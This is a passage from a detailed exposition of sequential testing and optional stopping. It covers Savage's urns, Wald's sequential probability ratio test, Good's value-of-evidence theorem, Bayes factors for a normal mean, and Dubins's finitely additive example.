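
Half of these reversals come from each urn. She was wrong in half of them, and further draws have begun to correct her, while in the rest she was right and an unlucky run has made her doubt it. She cannot tell from the balls which has happened, so her posterior of 1/2 is correct.

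The bound of 1/14 describes her uncertainty when she stops, not the rate at which further sampling would undo a mistaken conclusion. If she has wrongly concluded that the urn is mostly red, more draws are certain to bring her back to even odds. She may reasonably stop because she considers a mistake unlikely, but the low chance of reversal doesn't mean that further data would fail to correct a mistake.

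### A likelihood ratio of 27 from a prior of 1/100

Savage's rule stops on the likelihood ratio, which matches a fixed posterior only once the prior is fixed. His lead of three gives 27/28 because the urns start at even odds. Suppose instead that only one urn in a hundred is mostly red. The prior odds are then 1 to 99, and a ratio of 27 raises them to 27 to 99. The posterior is

$$\frac{27}{27+99}=\frac3{14}\approx0.21 .$$

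The experimenter has collected the same evidence as before, and the mostly black urn is still the better bet. In 2,700 experiments, the urn would be mostly red in 27, on average, and mostly black in 2,673. All 27 experiments with the mostly red urn reach a lead of three, and so do one in 27 of those with the mostly black urn, or 99. The urn is therefore mostly red in only 27 of the 126 experiments that stop.

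Kerridge's bound still holds. It limits how many experiments with the mostly black urn reach a lead of three, and 99 out of 2,673 is exactly 1/27. The bound does not cover the share of successes that are correct, which also depends on how many urns of each sort there were. To reach a posterior of 10/11 from a prior of 1/100, she needs a likelihood ratio of at least 990, which takes a lead of seven. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of reaching that lead is 1 in 2,187.

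A high prior has the opposite effect. If nine urns in ten are mostly red, a single red ball raises the posterior from 9/10 to 27/28, which is past 10/11. With a mostly black urn, she will at some point have drawn one more red ball than black in a third of all runs, while the general bound allows the posterior to reach 10/11 in up to 9/10 of runs.

Some stopping rules in use set a threshold on the posterior probability, and others set one on the Bayes factor. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for comparing two versions of a product, describes both. With two simple hypotheses and a known prior, one can convert either threshold into the other. A reader who knows only that an experimenter stopped at "ten to one" can't tell whether that figure includes the prior odds.

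## Wald's sequential test: when another observation is worth its cost

Savage's rule has only an upper boundary and does not account for the cost of draws. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds a lower boundary, at which the experimenter stops and accepts the other hypothesis. Wald devised it in 1943 at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime unit at Columbia University to which Savage also belonged.

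The problem came from weapons testing. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was studying anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers and wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a trial early. Trials of new ordnance could use thousands of rounds, but an experienced observer could sometimes tell much sooner that a shell was far better or far worse than hoped. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group's research, discussed this with the economist Milton Friedman, and they suspected that a test slightly inefficient at its full sample size could more than make up for it by often finishing early.

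They took the idea to Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollection that Wald was noncommittal at first. The next day Wald telephoned to say that the idea was logical but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that the tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. The National Defense Research Committee thought the results useful enough to keep from the enemy for a time, and Wald published them in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in June 1945. Factory inspectors already had a simpler scheme, proposed by Dodge and Romig in 1929, in which they judged a batch of goods from a small sample and took a second sample only in borderline cases.

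### Two boundaries and two error rates

The test uses two numbers, $A<1<B$. After each draw the experimenter computes the likelihood ratio $L_t$. If it is at least $B$ she decides for $H_1$, if it is at most $A$ she decides for $H_0$, and otherwise she draws again. Let $\alpha$ be the Type I error rate, and let $\beta$ be the Type II error rate, the probability of deciding for $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true. The sum over records that proved Kerridge's one-sided bound now works at both ends:

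$$\alpha\le\frac{1-\beta}{B},\qquad \beta\le A\,(1-\alpha).$$

If the likelihood ratio always lands exactly on a boundary, both inequalities become equalities. Solving them for the boundaries gives Wald's approximations:

$$A\approx\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha},\qquad B\approx\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

For error rates of 5 percent each, the boundaries are 1/19 and 19. The formulas do not depend on the distribution of the data, so the same boundaries apply to urns, shells or blood pressures.

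In most problems the likelihood ratio jumps past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. With the urns it goes from 9 to 27, so an experimenter who sets the upper boundary at 19 stops at a lead of three. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give the exact Type I error rate when the ratio lands on its boundaries, $\alpha=(1-A)/(B-A)$. For boundaries of 1/27 and 27 this is 1/28, or 3.6 percent. She asked for 5 percent, so her test is stricter than she requested and takes extra draws. In other problems one of the error rates can be slightly too high, though with $B=19$ the Type I rate cannot exceed 1/19, or 5.3 percent. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) stresses that Wald's approximate boundaries therefore guarantee neither the requested error rates nor the smallest sample, although researchers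 and statistical software use them very often.

### How many draws the test takes

Suppose the experimenter stops when either colour leads by $k$. With even prior odds, her posterior for the urn she chooses is then $3^k/(1+3^k)$. Posteriors at a stopping time are calibrated, so she chooses the wrong urn in a fraction $1/(1+3^k)$ of runs. By symmetry, the error rate is the same whichever urn she is drawing from.

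Wald's identity gives the expected number of draws. If the urn is mostly red, the lead $d_t$ of red over black grows by half a ball per draw on average, so $d_t-t/2$ is a martingale under $P_1$. It is not bounded, but its steps are, and the chance that she is still undecided shrinks geometrically, so the stopping time has a finite mean. Doob's theorem therefore applies and gives $E_1[d_\tau]=\tfrac12E_1[\tau]$. The final lead is $k$ when she is right and $-k$ when she is wrong, so

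$$E_1[\tau]=2\left(k\,\frac{3^k}{1+3^k}-k\,\frac{1}{1+3^k}\right)=\frac{2k\,(3^k-1)}{3^k+1}.$$

For $k=3$ this is 5.6 draws on average. An experimenter who fixed the number of draws in advance and went with the majority colour would need 11 to make as few mistakes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* similarly reports an average reduction of 50 percent or more in many cases. However, about 6 percent of runs take more than 11 draws.

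Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that a sequential probability ratio test minimizes the expected number of observations under both $H_0$ and $H_1$, among all tests whose two error rates are no higher than its own. No such test can need fewer observations on average under one hypothesis, even if it takes more under the other.

The theorem covers only the two distributions named in the hypotheses. Suppose the experimenter requires a lead of six, but the urn holds two red balls and two black. The lead $d_t$ is then a fair-coin random walk, for which $d_t^2-t$ is a martingale, so she needs $6^2=36$ draws on average. She would need about 12 with either of the original urns. A fixed sample with the same error rates takes 31 draws, so the sequential test is slower here, because neither hypothesis is true and the evidence keeps cancelling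 out.

### The boundaries as posterior thresholds

Once the prior is fixed, Wald's two boundaries on the likelihood ratio are also thresholds on the posterior. With even prior odds, boundaries of 1/27 and 27 correspond to posterior probabilities of 1/28 and 27/28.

With thresholds written this way, the martingale property gives the test's power, meaning the probability of deciding for $H_1$ when it is true. Suppose she stops at a posterior of $a$ or $1-a$, with no overshoot. Her posterior when she stops must average $\pi_0$, so she reaches the upper threshold with probability $(\pi_0-a)/(1-2a)$. By calibration, $H_1$ is true in a share $1-a$ of those runs. Dividing by the prior probability of $H_1$ gives

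$$\text{power}=\frac{(1-a)(\pi_0-a)}{(1-2a)\,\pi_0},$$

the formula in *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control* (2025). If a quarter of urns are mostly red and $a=1/28$, she reaches the upper threshold in 3 runs out of 13, and she identifies 89 percent of the mostly red urns.

The two ways of writing the test are no longer equivalent when the prior changes. If the boundaries on the likelihood ratio are fixed at 1/27 and 27, the experimenter always draws at least three balls, and her error rates under each hypothesis are the same whatever her prior. If the posterior thresholds are fixed at 1/28 and 27/28 instead, someone who believes that only one urn in a hundred is mostly red starts below the lower threshold, so she decides for the mostly black urn without drawing at all. Whether that is sensible depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how much effort a draw takes.

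### Why an unchanged expectation is no reason to stop

An experimenter may mistakenly conclude from the martingale property that even a free draw is pointless and she may as well stop, because her expected probability after the draw equals her current probability.

The urn example shows that this is a mistake. Before the first draw her posterior is 1/2, so if she has to name the urn she will be right half the time. One ball moves her posterior to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. In either case she can then name the more likely urn and be right with probability 3/4, even though her expected posterior is still 1/2.

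What she gains from deciding depends on the posterior through a bent function. If she names the likelier urn, she is right with probability $G(\pi)=\max(\pi,1-\pi)$, whose graph is a V with its lowest point at $\pi=1/2$. A V is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$E[G(\pi_{t+1})\mid\mathcal F_t]\;\ge\;G\big(E[\pi_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]\big)=G(\pi_t).$$

The last step of the proof uses the martingale property, the same fact that seemed to make the draw pointless. The proof shows that a free draw cannot lower her expected success.

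The same holds for any set of acts and any utilities. The expected utility of a single act is a straight line in $\pi$. The value of deciding well is the highest of these lines at each $\pi$, and the highest of several straight lines is always convex. I. J. Good's proof of 1967 reaches the same result by exchanging two operations. Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability of observing $x$ together with each hypothesis, multiplied by the utility of act $a$ under that hypothesis and added up over the hypotheses. Then

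$$\sum_x\max_a f(x,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_x f(x,a).$$

The left side is the expected utility of someone who chooses an act after seeing the result, and the right side is that of someone who must choose one act for all results. For the first ball from the urn, naming the matching colour contributes 3/8 after either colour, a total of 3/4. Naming "mostly red" regardless contributes 3/8 after red and 1/8 after black, a total of 1/2.

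Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. If a horse has one probability of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot, and both are correct relative to their evidence, why should anyone base a bet on the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of Good's answer to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. Savage also gave a proof in his 1954 book.

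#### When free evidence is worth nothing

An observation has no value when some act is best after every possible result, because the experimenter could choose that act without looking. Suppose she has drawn one red ball and her posterior probability that the urn is the mostly red one is 3/4. Another red ball would raise it to 9/10, and a black one would lower it to 1/2, where naming the mostly red urn is still as good as the alternative. Neither result gives her a reason to change her answer, so this one draw would leave her overall chance of being right at 3/4.

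Two more draws are a different matter. If both are black, black leads by one and she changes her answer. Her chance of error falls from 0.25 to 0.156. A draw that is worthless by itself can therefore be worth making as the first of several, and an experimenter who looks only one draw ahead will stop too soon. (Clinical trialists look further ahead in a similar way when they compute the predictive probability that a trial will end in success.)

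Ramsey's version has no such dead zones. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey let the act vary continuously, like the size of a stake, so every change in probability slightly changes the best act. The value function is then curved everywhere, and any evidence that could change the probability has positive value. The urns have dead zones because the experimenter can only give one of two answers, and most small changes in her posterior don't change which answer is better.

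#### What else the argument needs

Good's conclusion requires more than a constant expectation. Suppose a coin toss unrelated to the urn moves someone's probability from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. Her expected probability is still 1/2, and the average of $G$ has risen to 3/4, so she will feel better informed, but she will still be right only half the time. A real posterior is calibrated, meaning that, given that she will end up at 3/4, the probability of $H_1$ is already 3/4. Skyrms shows that the learning itself only has to meet a condition of this kind for Good's theorem to hold, so the change in belief need not come from an observation that the learner could put into words.

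The experimenter can expect her posterior to drift towards the true hypothesis without expecting it to move towards either urn in particular. *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses this drift. After one ball, the probability she gives to whichever urn is on the table averages 5/8, up from 1/2.

The theorem also assumes that the observation is free, that making it does not change the state of the world or the available acts, and that the agent knows she will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms illustrates the assumption about the world with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry. When such assumptions fail, evidence can have negative value. In ordinary experiments, the assumption that fails most often is that the observation is free.

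### The optimal stopping equation

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and each draw costs $c$. An experimenter with posterior $\pi$ can decide for $H_0$, with an expected loss of $\pi$, or for $H_1$, with an expected loss of $1-\pi$, or she can pay for another draw. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the lowest total she can expect to pay from now on, counting both draws and mistakes. It satisfies

$$\rho(\pi)=\min\Big\{\pi,\;\;1-\pi,\;\;c+E\big[\rho(\pi_{t+1})\mid\pi_t=\pi\big]\Big\}.$$

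The equation leaves out what she has already spent, because she cannot recover it by stopping. The third term contains $\rho$ itself, the risk if she continues to choose optimally after the next draw, so the equation accounts for draws beyond the next one.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, worked out this approach at the RAND Corporation for choices among several actions. They first found the best procedure with a limit on the number of observations, then the best procedure without one. With no draws left, the risk is the smaller of $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. From this one can compute the risk with one draw left, then with two, and so on. Suppose the experimenter has drawn one red ball, at a cost of 0.02 per draw. If she decides now, her risk is 0.25. Drawing exactly one more ball raises it to 0.27, because the draw adds 0.02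 and does not lower her expected chance of error. If she may draw up to two more, she draws one, stops if it is red, and draws again if it is black, which lowers the risk to 0.184. With no limit on draws, the risk is 0.127. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* applies the same method, dynamic programming, to Wald's problem.

The posteriors at which she should continue form a single interval. Any plan has one expected cost if $H_1$ is true and another if $H_0$ is true, so its risk is a straight line in $\pi$. Let $D(\pi)$ be the lowest risk among plans that begin with at least one more draw. It is concave because it is the minimum of straight lines. Deciding for $H_0$ has risk $\pi$, which is zero at $\pi=0$, while drawing has risk at least $c$ there. The difference $D(\pi)-\pi$ therefore starts above zero, and because it is concave, it crosses zero at most once. Up to some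 threshold, then, deciding for $H_0$ is at least as good as drawing, and beyond it deciding for $H_0$ is worse. The same argument starting from $\pi=1$ gives a threshold for $H_1$. She should draw between the two thresholds, and if $c$ is so large that nothing lies between them, she should decide at once.

Because the draws are independent and each costs the same, $D$ is the same function after every draw and the thresholds stay fixed. For a given prior, they are the two boundaries of Wald's test. Unequal losses change only the values of the thresholds. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* allows separate costs for a false positive and a false negative, which multiply $1-\pi$ and $\pi$ in the equation.

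Wald and Wolfowitz used the connection in reverse. For any prior and any pair of boundaries, some choice of losses and sampling cost makes the test with those boundaries the plan with the lowest risk. A rival test with error rates no higher therefore cannot need fewer draws when averaged over the prior, or its risk would be lower still. This holds even for priors that put almost all their weight on one hypothesis, so the rival cannot need fewer draws on average under either hypothesis. Finding the boundaries from given losses is harder in general, as *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) notes before giving a more direct proof for cases like the urns. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the theorem for such cases from Wald's lower bound on the number of observations. The test meets that bound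 exactly when every observation moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio up or down by one fixed amount. In other problems, any gap between the test and the bound is due to overshoot.

### The urns with a price on each draw

For the urns, the boundaries are easy to find. The two mistakes cost the same and the prior odds are even, so the best rule is to stop when either colour leads by some number $k$. Its risk is

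$$\frac1{1+3^k}+c\,\frac{2k\,(3^k-1)}{3^k+1}.$$

| Lead required | Chance of error | Expected draws | Risk at c = 0.02 | Risk at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 0.270 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2 | 0.164 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 5.6 | 0.147 | 0.314 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 7.8 | 0.168 | 0.402 |

At a cost of 0.02 per draw, she should wait for a lead of three, and at 0.05, for a lead of two. At the lower cost her risk is 0.147, of which about 0.111 is the expected cost of the draws. If she had to fix the number of draws in advance, her best choice at that cost would be five, and her risk would rise to 0.204.

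When red leads by two, whether she should draw again depends on the price per draw. Her posterior is then 9/10. The next ball is red with probability 0.7, which would raise her posterior to 27/28, and black with probability 0.3, which would lower it to 3/4. The average is 9/10 whatever the price, as the martingale property requires. If she stops, her risk is 0.100. If she continues until one colour leads by three, she will need 2.4 more draws on average, and her chance of error will fall to 0.036. Including the cost of those draws, her total risk is 0.083 at 0.02 per draw, so she should continue, and 0.154 at 0.05 per draw, so she should stop.

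Stopping at a lead of three is best when a draw costs between about 0.011 and 0.027, a lead of two is best up to about 0.068, and a lead of one is best up to 0.25. Above that, she should guess without drawing. When draws cost little, raising the lead by one takes about two more draws and cuts the chance of error to about a third, so the cost per draw has to fall to roughly a third before raising it again is worthwhile.

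With a different prior and the same costs, it can be best not to draw at all. If only one urn in a hundred is mostly red, guessing "mostly black" immediately has a risk of 0.01. Drawing a single ball costs 0.02, which is more than it could save even if it removed all risk of a mistake.

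## Armitage's normal mean: when persistent sampling makes a conclusion certain

In Savage's urn example and Wald's test, each hypothesis fixes a single distribution for the data. Armitage instead asked Savage about observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean $\mu$, which could be any number.

Suppose the experimenter starts with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. After $n$ observations with average $\bar x$, her posterior for $\mu$ is normal, with centre $\bar x$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. Let $z_n=\sqrt n\,\bar x$, the number of standard errors between her average and zero. A two-sided significance test at the 5 percent level rejects $\mu=0$ when $|z_n|>1.96$. When $|z_n|=1.96$, her posterior puts only 2.5 percent of its probability on the side of zero opposite $\bar x$.

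Armitage agreed that the stopping rule does not change the posterior, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. Savage had said that an experimenter who uses ordinary significance tests can be sure of reaching any significance level if she keeps sampling long enough. Armitage asked whether she could not also be sure of pushing zero as far as she likes into the tail of a posterior.

### If the mean is exactly zero

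If $\mu=0$, an experimenter who can keep sampling without limit is certain to reach a $z_n$ beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other. At any one sample size, $z_n$ has a standard normal distribution, so this happens with probability 5 percent. The correlation between $z_m$ and a later $z_n$ is $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.1 when the sample is a hundred times larger. Each hundredfold increase therefore gives her another, nearly independent chance, and she will eventually succeed. The same argument works for 3 standard errors, or 10.

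The law of the iterated logarithm gives the size of these excursions. With probability one when $\mu=0$,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{|z_n|}{\sqrt{2\log\log n}}=1 ,$$

so $|z_n|$ comes close to the curve $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ again and again but eventually stops rising above it by any fixed percentage. The curve has no upper limit, but it climbs extremely slowly. It reaches 1.96 at about $n=920$ and 3 at about $n=10^{39}$. Lucky runs get there sooner. If she tests after every observation, the chance that she has passed 1.96 at least once is about 19 percent after 10 observations, 37 percent after 100 and 53 percent after 1,000.

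When $\mu=0$, she is certain to stop, but the mean stopping time is infinite. Let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ observations. Then $S_n^2-n$ is a martingale, and if the stopping time $\tau$ had a finite mean, $E[S_\tau^2]$ would equal $E[\tau]$. But she stops only when $S_\tau^2\ge1.96^2\,\tau$, so $E[S_\tau^2]$ is at least $3.84\,E[\tau]$ and the two cannot be equal.

A proper prior does not prevent this. If her prior for $\mu$ is standard normal, the centre of her posterior lies $z_n\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ posterior standard deviations from zero, which is almost the same as the $z_n$ under the flat prior. So Armitage was right about $\mu=0$, both for the flat prior and for any ordinary smooth prior.

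### Savage's tenth

Savage nevertheless applied his perpetual-motion answer to this problem too. He considered a listener whose prior spreads broadly around zero. If $\mu$ is in fact negative, he said, an experimenter has at most a one-in-ten chance of raising the listener's odds that $\mu$ is positive to ten times their starting value.

This is the bound proved for the urns, with $P_0$ now the distribution of the data averaged over the negative values of $\mu$, weighted by the listener's prior. If the data arrived continuously instead of as separate observations, the chance would be exactly a tenth, because a determined experimenter always succeeds if $\mu$ is positive and the odds would land exactly on the threshold, as they did with the urns.

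At particular values of $\mu$ the chance can be much higher. Savage conceded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* that if $\mu$ is only very slightly negative, the experimenter is almost sure to convince the listener that it is positive. If $\mu=-0.001$, the drift takes a million observations to reach one standard error, and until then the data behave much as they would if $\mu$ were 0. Savage replied that the listener had felt sure from the start that $\mu$ was not so close to zero. A standard normal prior, for example, puts only 0.8 percent probability on values within 0.01 of zero.

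Let $r(\mu)$ be the chance that the experimenter misleads the listener when the mean is $\mu$. Savage's result is a prior-averaged guarantee, which limits the average of $r(\mu)$ over the prior. A fixed-parameter guarantee would limit $r(\mu)$ at each value of $\mu$ separately, as a limit on the Type I error rate does for each value in the null hypothesis. If $r(\mu)$ averages at most 1/10 over the negative values, the values where it exceeds 1/2 have at most a fifth of the prior weight on negative values, but $r(\mu)$ can still be nearly 1 in a small region.

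If the experimenter fixes the sample size in advance, no such region exists. With a prior symmetric about zero, a tenfold rise in the odds takes the posterior probability that $\mu$ is positive to 10/11. Under the standard normal prior, a fixed sample reaches that posterior probability with a chance of at most 1/11 when $\mu=0$, and less when $\mu$ is negative. Optional stopping raises the chance at zero to 1. It also raises the average chance over the negative values to as much as a tenth, from a level never much above 1 percent with a fixed sample. Savage's bound still limits that average, but the average describes the experimenter's real risk only if the prior gives the right weight to values near zero. A scientist who mostly studies effects that are tiny or absent will mislead herself far more often than her prior implies.

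*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) accepts that averaging over the prior is sensible for someone who truly believes it, but finds that optional stopping makes the conclusions more sensitive to the choice of prior than a fixed sample size does. It illustrates what believing a prior involves with Jeffreys' prior for an unknown proportion, a standard default that puts about 41 percent of its weight on proportions below 0.1 or above 0.9. Anyone who believed this prior would accept bets at those odds that the true proportion is so extreme, but many researchers who use it for convenience would refuse them.

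### The error-statistical objection

I. J. Good liked to say that a follower of R. A. Fisher's significance tests can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2014) recalls telling him that a tester who reports the 5 percent level after testing repeatedly has already broken the rules, which require reporting the error rate of the whole procedure. She said the Bayesian is the one allowed to cheat, because a Bayesian may leave out the stopping rule. Good replied that he had never thought of it that way.

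Mayo rejects the argument that the stopping rule is only an intention in the experimenter's head. If a researcher samples until $|z_n|\ge1.96$, with no upper limit, the experiment can only end in a significant result. An experiment planned for 169 observations usually ends without one if $\mu=0$. These are different procedures, whatever the researchers were thinking, and the first would have rejected $\mu=0$ whether or not it was true. On Mayo's account, data support a claim only if the procedure would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. She quotes David Cox, who wrote in 1977 that this one example is enough to refute the strong likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends on the data only through the likelihoods.

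The Bayesian version of the rule is to sample until the 95 percent posterior interval for $\mu$ excludes zero. Berger and Wolpert, whom Mayo quotes, accept that an experimenter who does this has honestly brought the Bayesian to perceive that $\mu\ne0$, but add that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist's viewpoint. Mayo finds this admission striking, and Berger and Wolpert do concede the error rate. But a flat or smooth prior gives $\mu=0$ probability zero, and that probability stays zero throughout sampling, so the experimenter has not changed the Bayesian's belief about whether $\mu$ is exactly zero.

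The statistician Stephen Senn makes a similar reply in the comments on Mayo's essay. A Bayesian who thinks the null hypothesis may be true puts a lump of prior probability on it, and this pulls every conclusion towards the null, whether or not anyone stopped early. He says that demanding a further adjustment for optional stopping is like calling a driver reckless for not checking the weather before deciding on a seat belt, when the driver always wears one. Mayo answers that the protection then comes from the prior belief, not the data. She is right, but the lump restores a guarantee at $\mu=0$ itself, which Savage's average did not.

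### A lump of probability on zero

Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that $\mu=0$, with prior probability 1/2. Under $H_1$, $\mu$ has a standard normal prior. The Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio averaged over this prior, depends on the data only through $\bar x$. Under $H_0$ the average $\bar x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, and under $H_1$ it has mean 0 and variance $1+1/n$. Dividing the second density by the first gives

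$$B_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\!\left(\frac{n^2\bar x^2}{2(n+1)}\right).$$

For large samples this is close to $e^{z_n^2/2}/\sqrt n$. The factor $e^{z_n^2/2}$ is the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting $\mu$ to $\mu = 0$. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ appears because the data are compatible only with values of $\mu$ in a narrow band around $\bar x$, and as $n$ grows, the band narrows and contains less of the prior.

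The same $z$ therefore counts for less and less as the sample grows. To reach a Bayes factor of $B$ she needs

$$z_n^2=\frac{n+1}{n}\big(2\log B+\log(n+1)\big),$$

which grows like $\log n$. When $\mu=0$, the law of the iterated logarithm supplies only about $2\log\log n$.

| Observations | Bayes factor at z = 1.96 | z needed for a Bayes factor of 10 | Iterated-logarithm curve |
|---|---|---|---|
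| 10 | 1.73 | 2.78 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 3.05 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 3.72 | 2.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 4.29 | 2.29 |

A result that is just significant at the 5 percent level after 10,000 observations favours $\mu=0$ by about 15 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0, the Bayes factor against $\mu=0$ tends to zero with probability one, so an experimenter who has not reached a Bayes factor of 10 early probably never will. By Kerridge's bound, her chance of ever reaching it is at most 1/10. Because $H_0$ is now a simple hypothesis, this bound holds at $\mu=0$ itself, even if the prior on $\mu$ under $H_1$ is wrong.

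### Cox's rejoinder

Cox objected at the London meeting that this argument addresses a different question. After a very large sample with a small average, either $\mu$ is 0 or it is a nonzero value in a band around zero whose width is roughly $1/\sqrt n$. The Bayesian gave the band a very small prior probability, so Cox thought she had partly prejudged the issue. He wanted to know whether the data are consistent with $\mu=0$, and thought he could check this with tail areas, without a prior that gives small nonzero values almost no probability.

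Suppose that 10,000 observations average 0.01, so that $z=1$. The Bayes factor favours zero by about 61 to 1, even though the likelihood of $\mu=0.01$ is 1.65 times that of $\mu=0$. This happens because the alternative spreads nearly all its prior weight over values the data have ruled out. If $\mu$ really is 0.01, an experimenter who samples until the Bayes factor favours zero by ten to one will very probably get that result. The lump of prior probability at zero protects her against wrongly rejecting an exact zero, but not against wrongly accepting zero when the true mean is close to it.

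Savage agreed that such a prior often misrepresents a person's beliefs. He said his own prejudice against values near zero was often weaker than the simple model implied. He thought the remedy was a better prior, since tail areas are not consistent with any prior. Good suggested a density that rises to infinity at zero, and added that an assumption suitable for a moderate experiment may not suit a huge one. A proper prior of this kind can lower the $z_n^2$ needed for a Bayes factor of 10 from about $\log n$ to a little more than $2\log\log n$. It cannot lower it further, because the Bayes factor would then reach 10 with probability 1 when $\mu=0$, which Kerridge's bound rules out.

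Good also proposed a way to find out one's prior, which he called the device of imaginary results. Suppose someone guesses forty cards in a row correctly, each with five equally likely faces. This would happen by chance about once in $9\times10^{27}$ attempts. Anyone who would then believe in extrasensory perception must already give it a prior probability above roughly 1 in $9\times10^{27}$. In Armitage's problem, an experimenter can imagine 10,000 observations with $z=1.96$ and ask herself whether she would bet 15 to 1 that the mean is exactly zero. If she wouldn't, the standard normal is not her prior under $H_1$.

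### Priors with infinite weight

Savage ended his reply by asking whether optional stopping, which does not matter when prior probabilities are well defined, should matter when they are vague. He said nobody had yet produced an example that strongly suggested it should. Statisticians usually express vagueness with an improper prior, a weighting whose total is infinite, such as the flat prior on $\mu$.

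All the guarantees so far are about $P$, the joint distribution of the parameter and the data. With an improper prior, there is no such distribution. The initial odds that $\mu$ is positive are infinity to infinity, so "ten times the initial odds" is meaningless, and so is the average of $r(\mu)$ over the prior.

In Armitage's problem the difficulty lasts for only one observation. If the first observation is 0.5, the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution, normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the odds that $\mu$ is positive are 2.24 to 1. The experimenter can then treat this posterior as her prior, and Savage's bound applies to any tenfold rise in the odds from 2.24.

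If the prior under $H_1$ is flat, a test of $\mu=0$ remains arbitrary however much data is collected. Multiplying the prior by 100 leaves the posterior for $\mu$ within $H_1$ unchanged but multiplies the Bayes factor for $H_1$ by 100, and nothing determines the right constant. Very wide proper priors do not solve this. If $\mu$ has a normal prior with standard deviation 1,000, then 100 observations with $z=3$ favour $\mu=0$ by 111 to 1. As the prior widens further, the Bayes factor for $H_1$ tends to zero whatever the data, so the experimenter ends up concluding that $\mu=0$.

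In some tests, improper priors are harmless if they apply only to a nuisance parameter, one that both hypotheses share and that the test is not about. In the one-sample t-test the standard deviation $\sigma$ is unknown, and Harold Jeffreys's Bayesian version gives it the weight $1/\sigma$ under both hypotheses, which is a right Haar prior. The prior's arbitrary constant cancels in the Bayes factor. Changing the units of measurement changes $\sigma$ but not the Bayes factor, so the Bayes factor depends only on the ratios between observations. Under the null hypothesis these ratios have the same distribution for every $\sigma$, so the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for them and the usual bound holds whatever $\sigma$ is. Hendriksen and colleagues add that, in this setting, the right Haar prior also avoids the marginalization paradox, an inconsistency that often affects inference from improper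 priors.

### Dubins's number

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, preferred another way of being vague about an infinite set, which was to allow a fair lottery with one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each ticket must have probability zero, since equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1, yet some ticket is certain to win. This breaks countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti accepted the rule for finitely many events (finite additivity) but rejected it as a general requirement for infinitely many. He complained that countable additivity, a purely formal axiom, forces everyone to give nearly all the probability to some finite set of tickets.

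The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example of what follows, which Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, analyses. A screen will show a whole number. Under hypothesis $A$, the number comes from de Finetti's lottery. Under $B$, the number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. Each hypothesis has prior probability 1/2. After seeing the number $n$, an observer applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(B\mid n)=\frac{\tfrac12\,2^{-n}}{\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\,2^{-n}}=1 .$$

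This holds for every $n$. She gives $B$ a probability of 1/2 now, but knows that she will be certain of it once she sees the number, whatever it is. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in a 1996 paper. A single observation is enough, so it requires no persistence or clever stopping rule.

The direct proof that the posterior is a martingale fails at its last step, which requires the probabilities of all possible observations under $A$ to add up to 1. Here they add up to $0+0+0+\cdots=0$. The shorter proof fails because it uses the law of iterated expectations, which relies on conglomerability. Probabilities are conglomerable in a partition (a list of exclusive possibilities, one of which must occur) if, whenever an event's probability lies between two limits given each member of the partition, its unconditional probability lies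 between the same limits. In Dubins's example, the probability of $B$ is 1 given each number but 1/2 overall. Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition. According to a 1984 result of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that Howson cites, probabilities that are only finitely additive are, under quite general conditions, not conglomerable in some countable partition.

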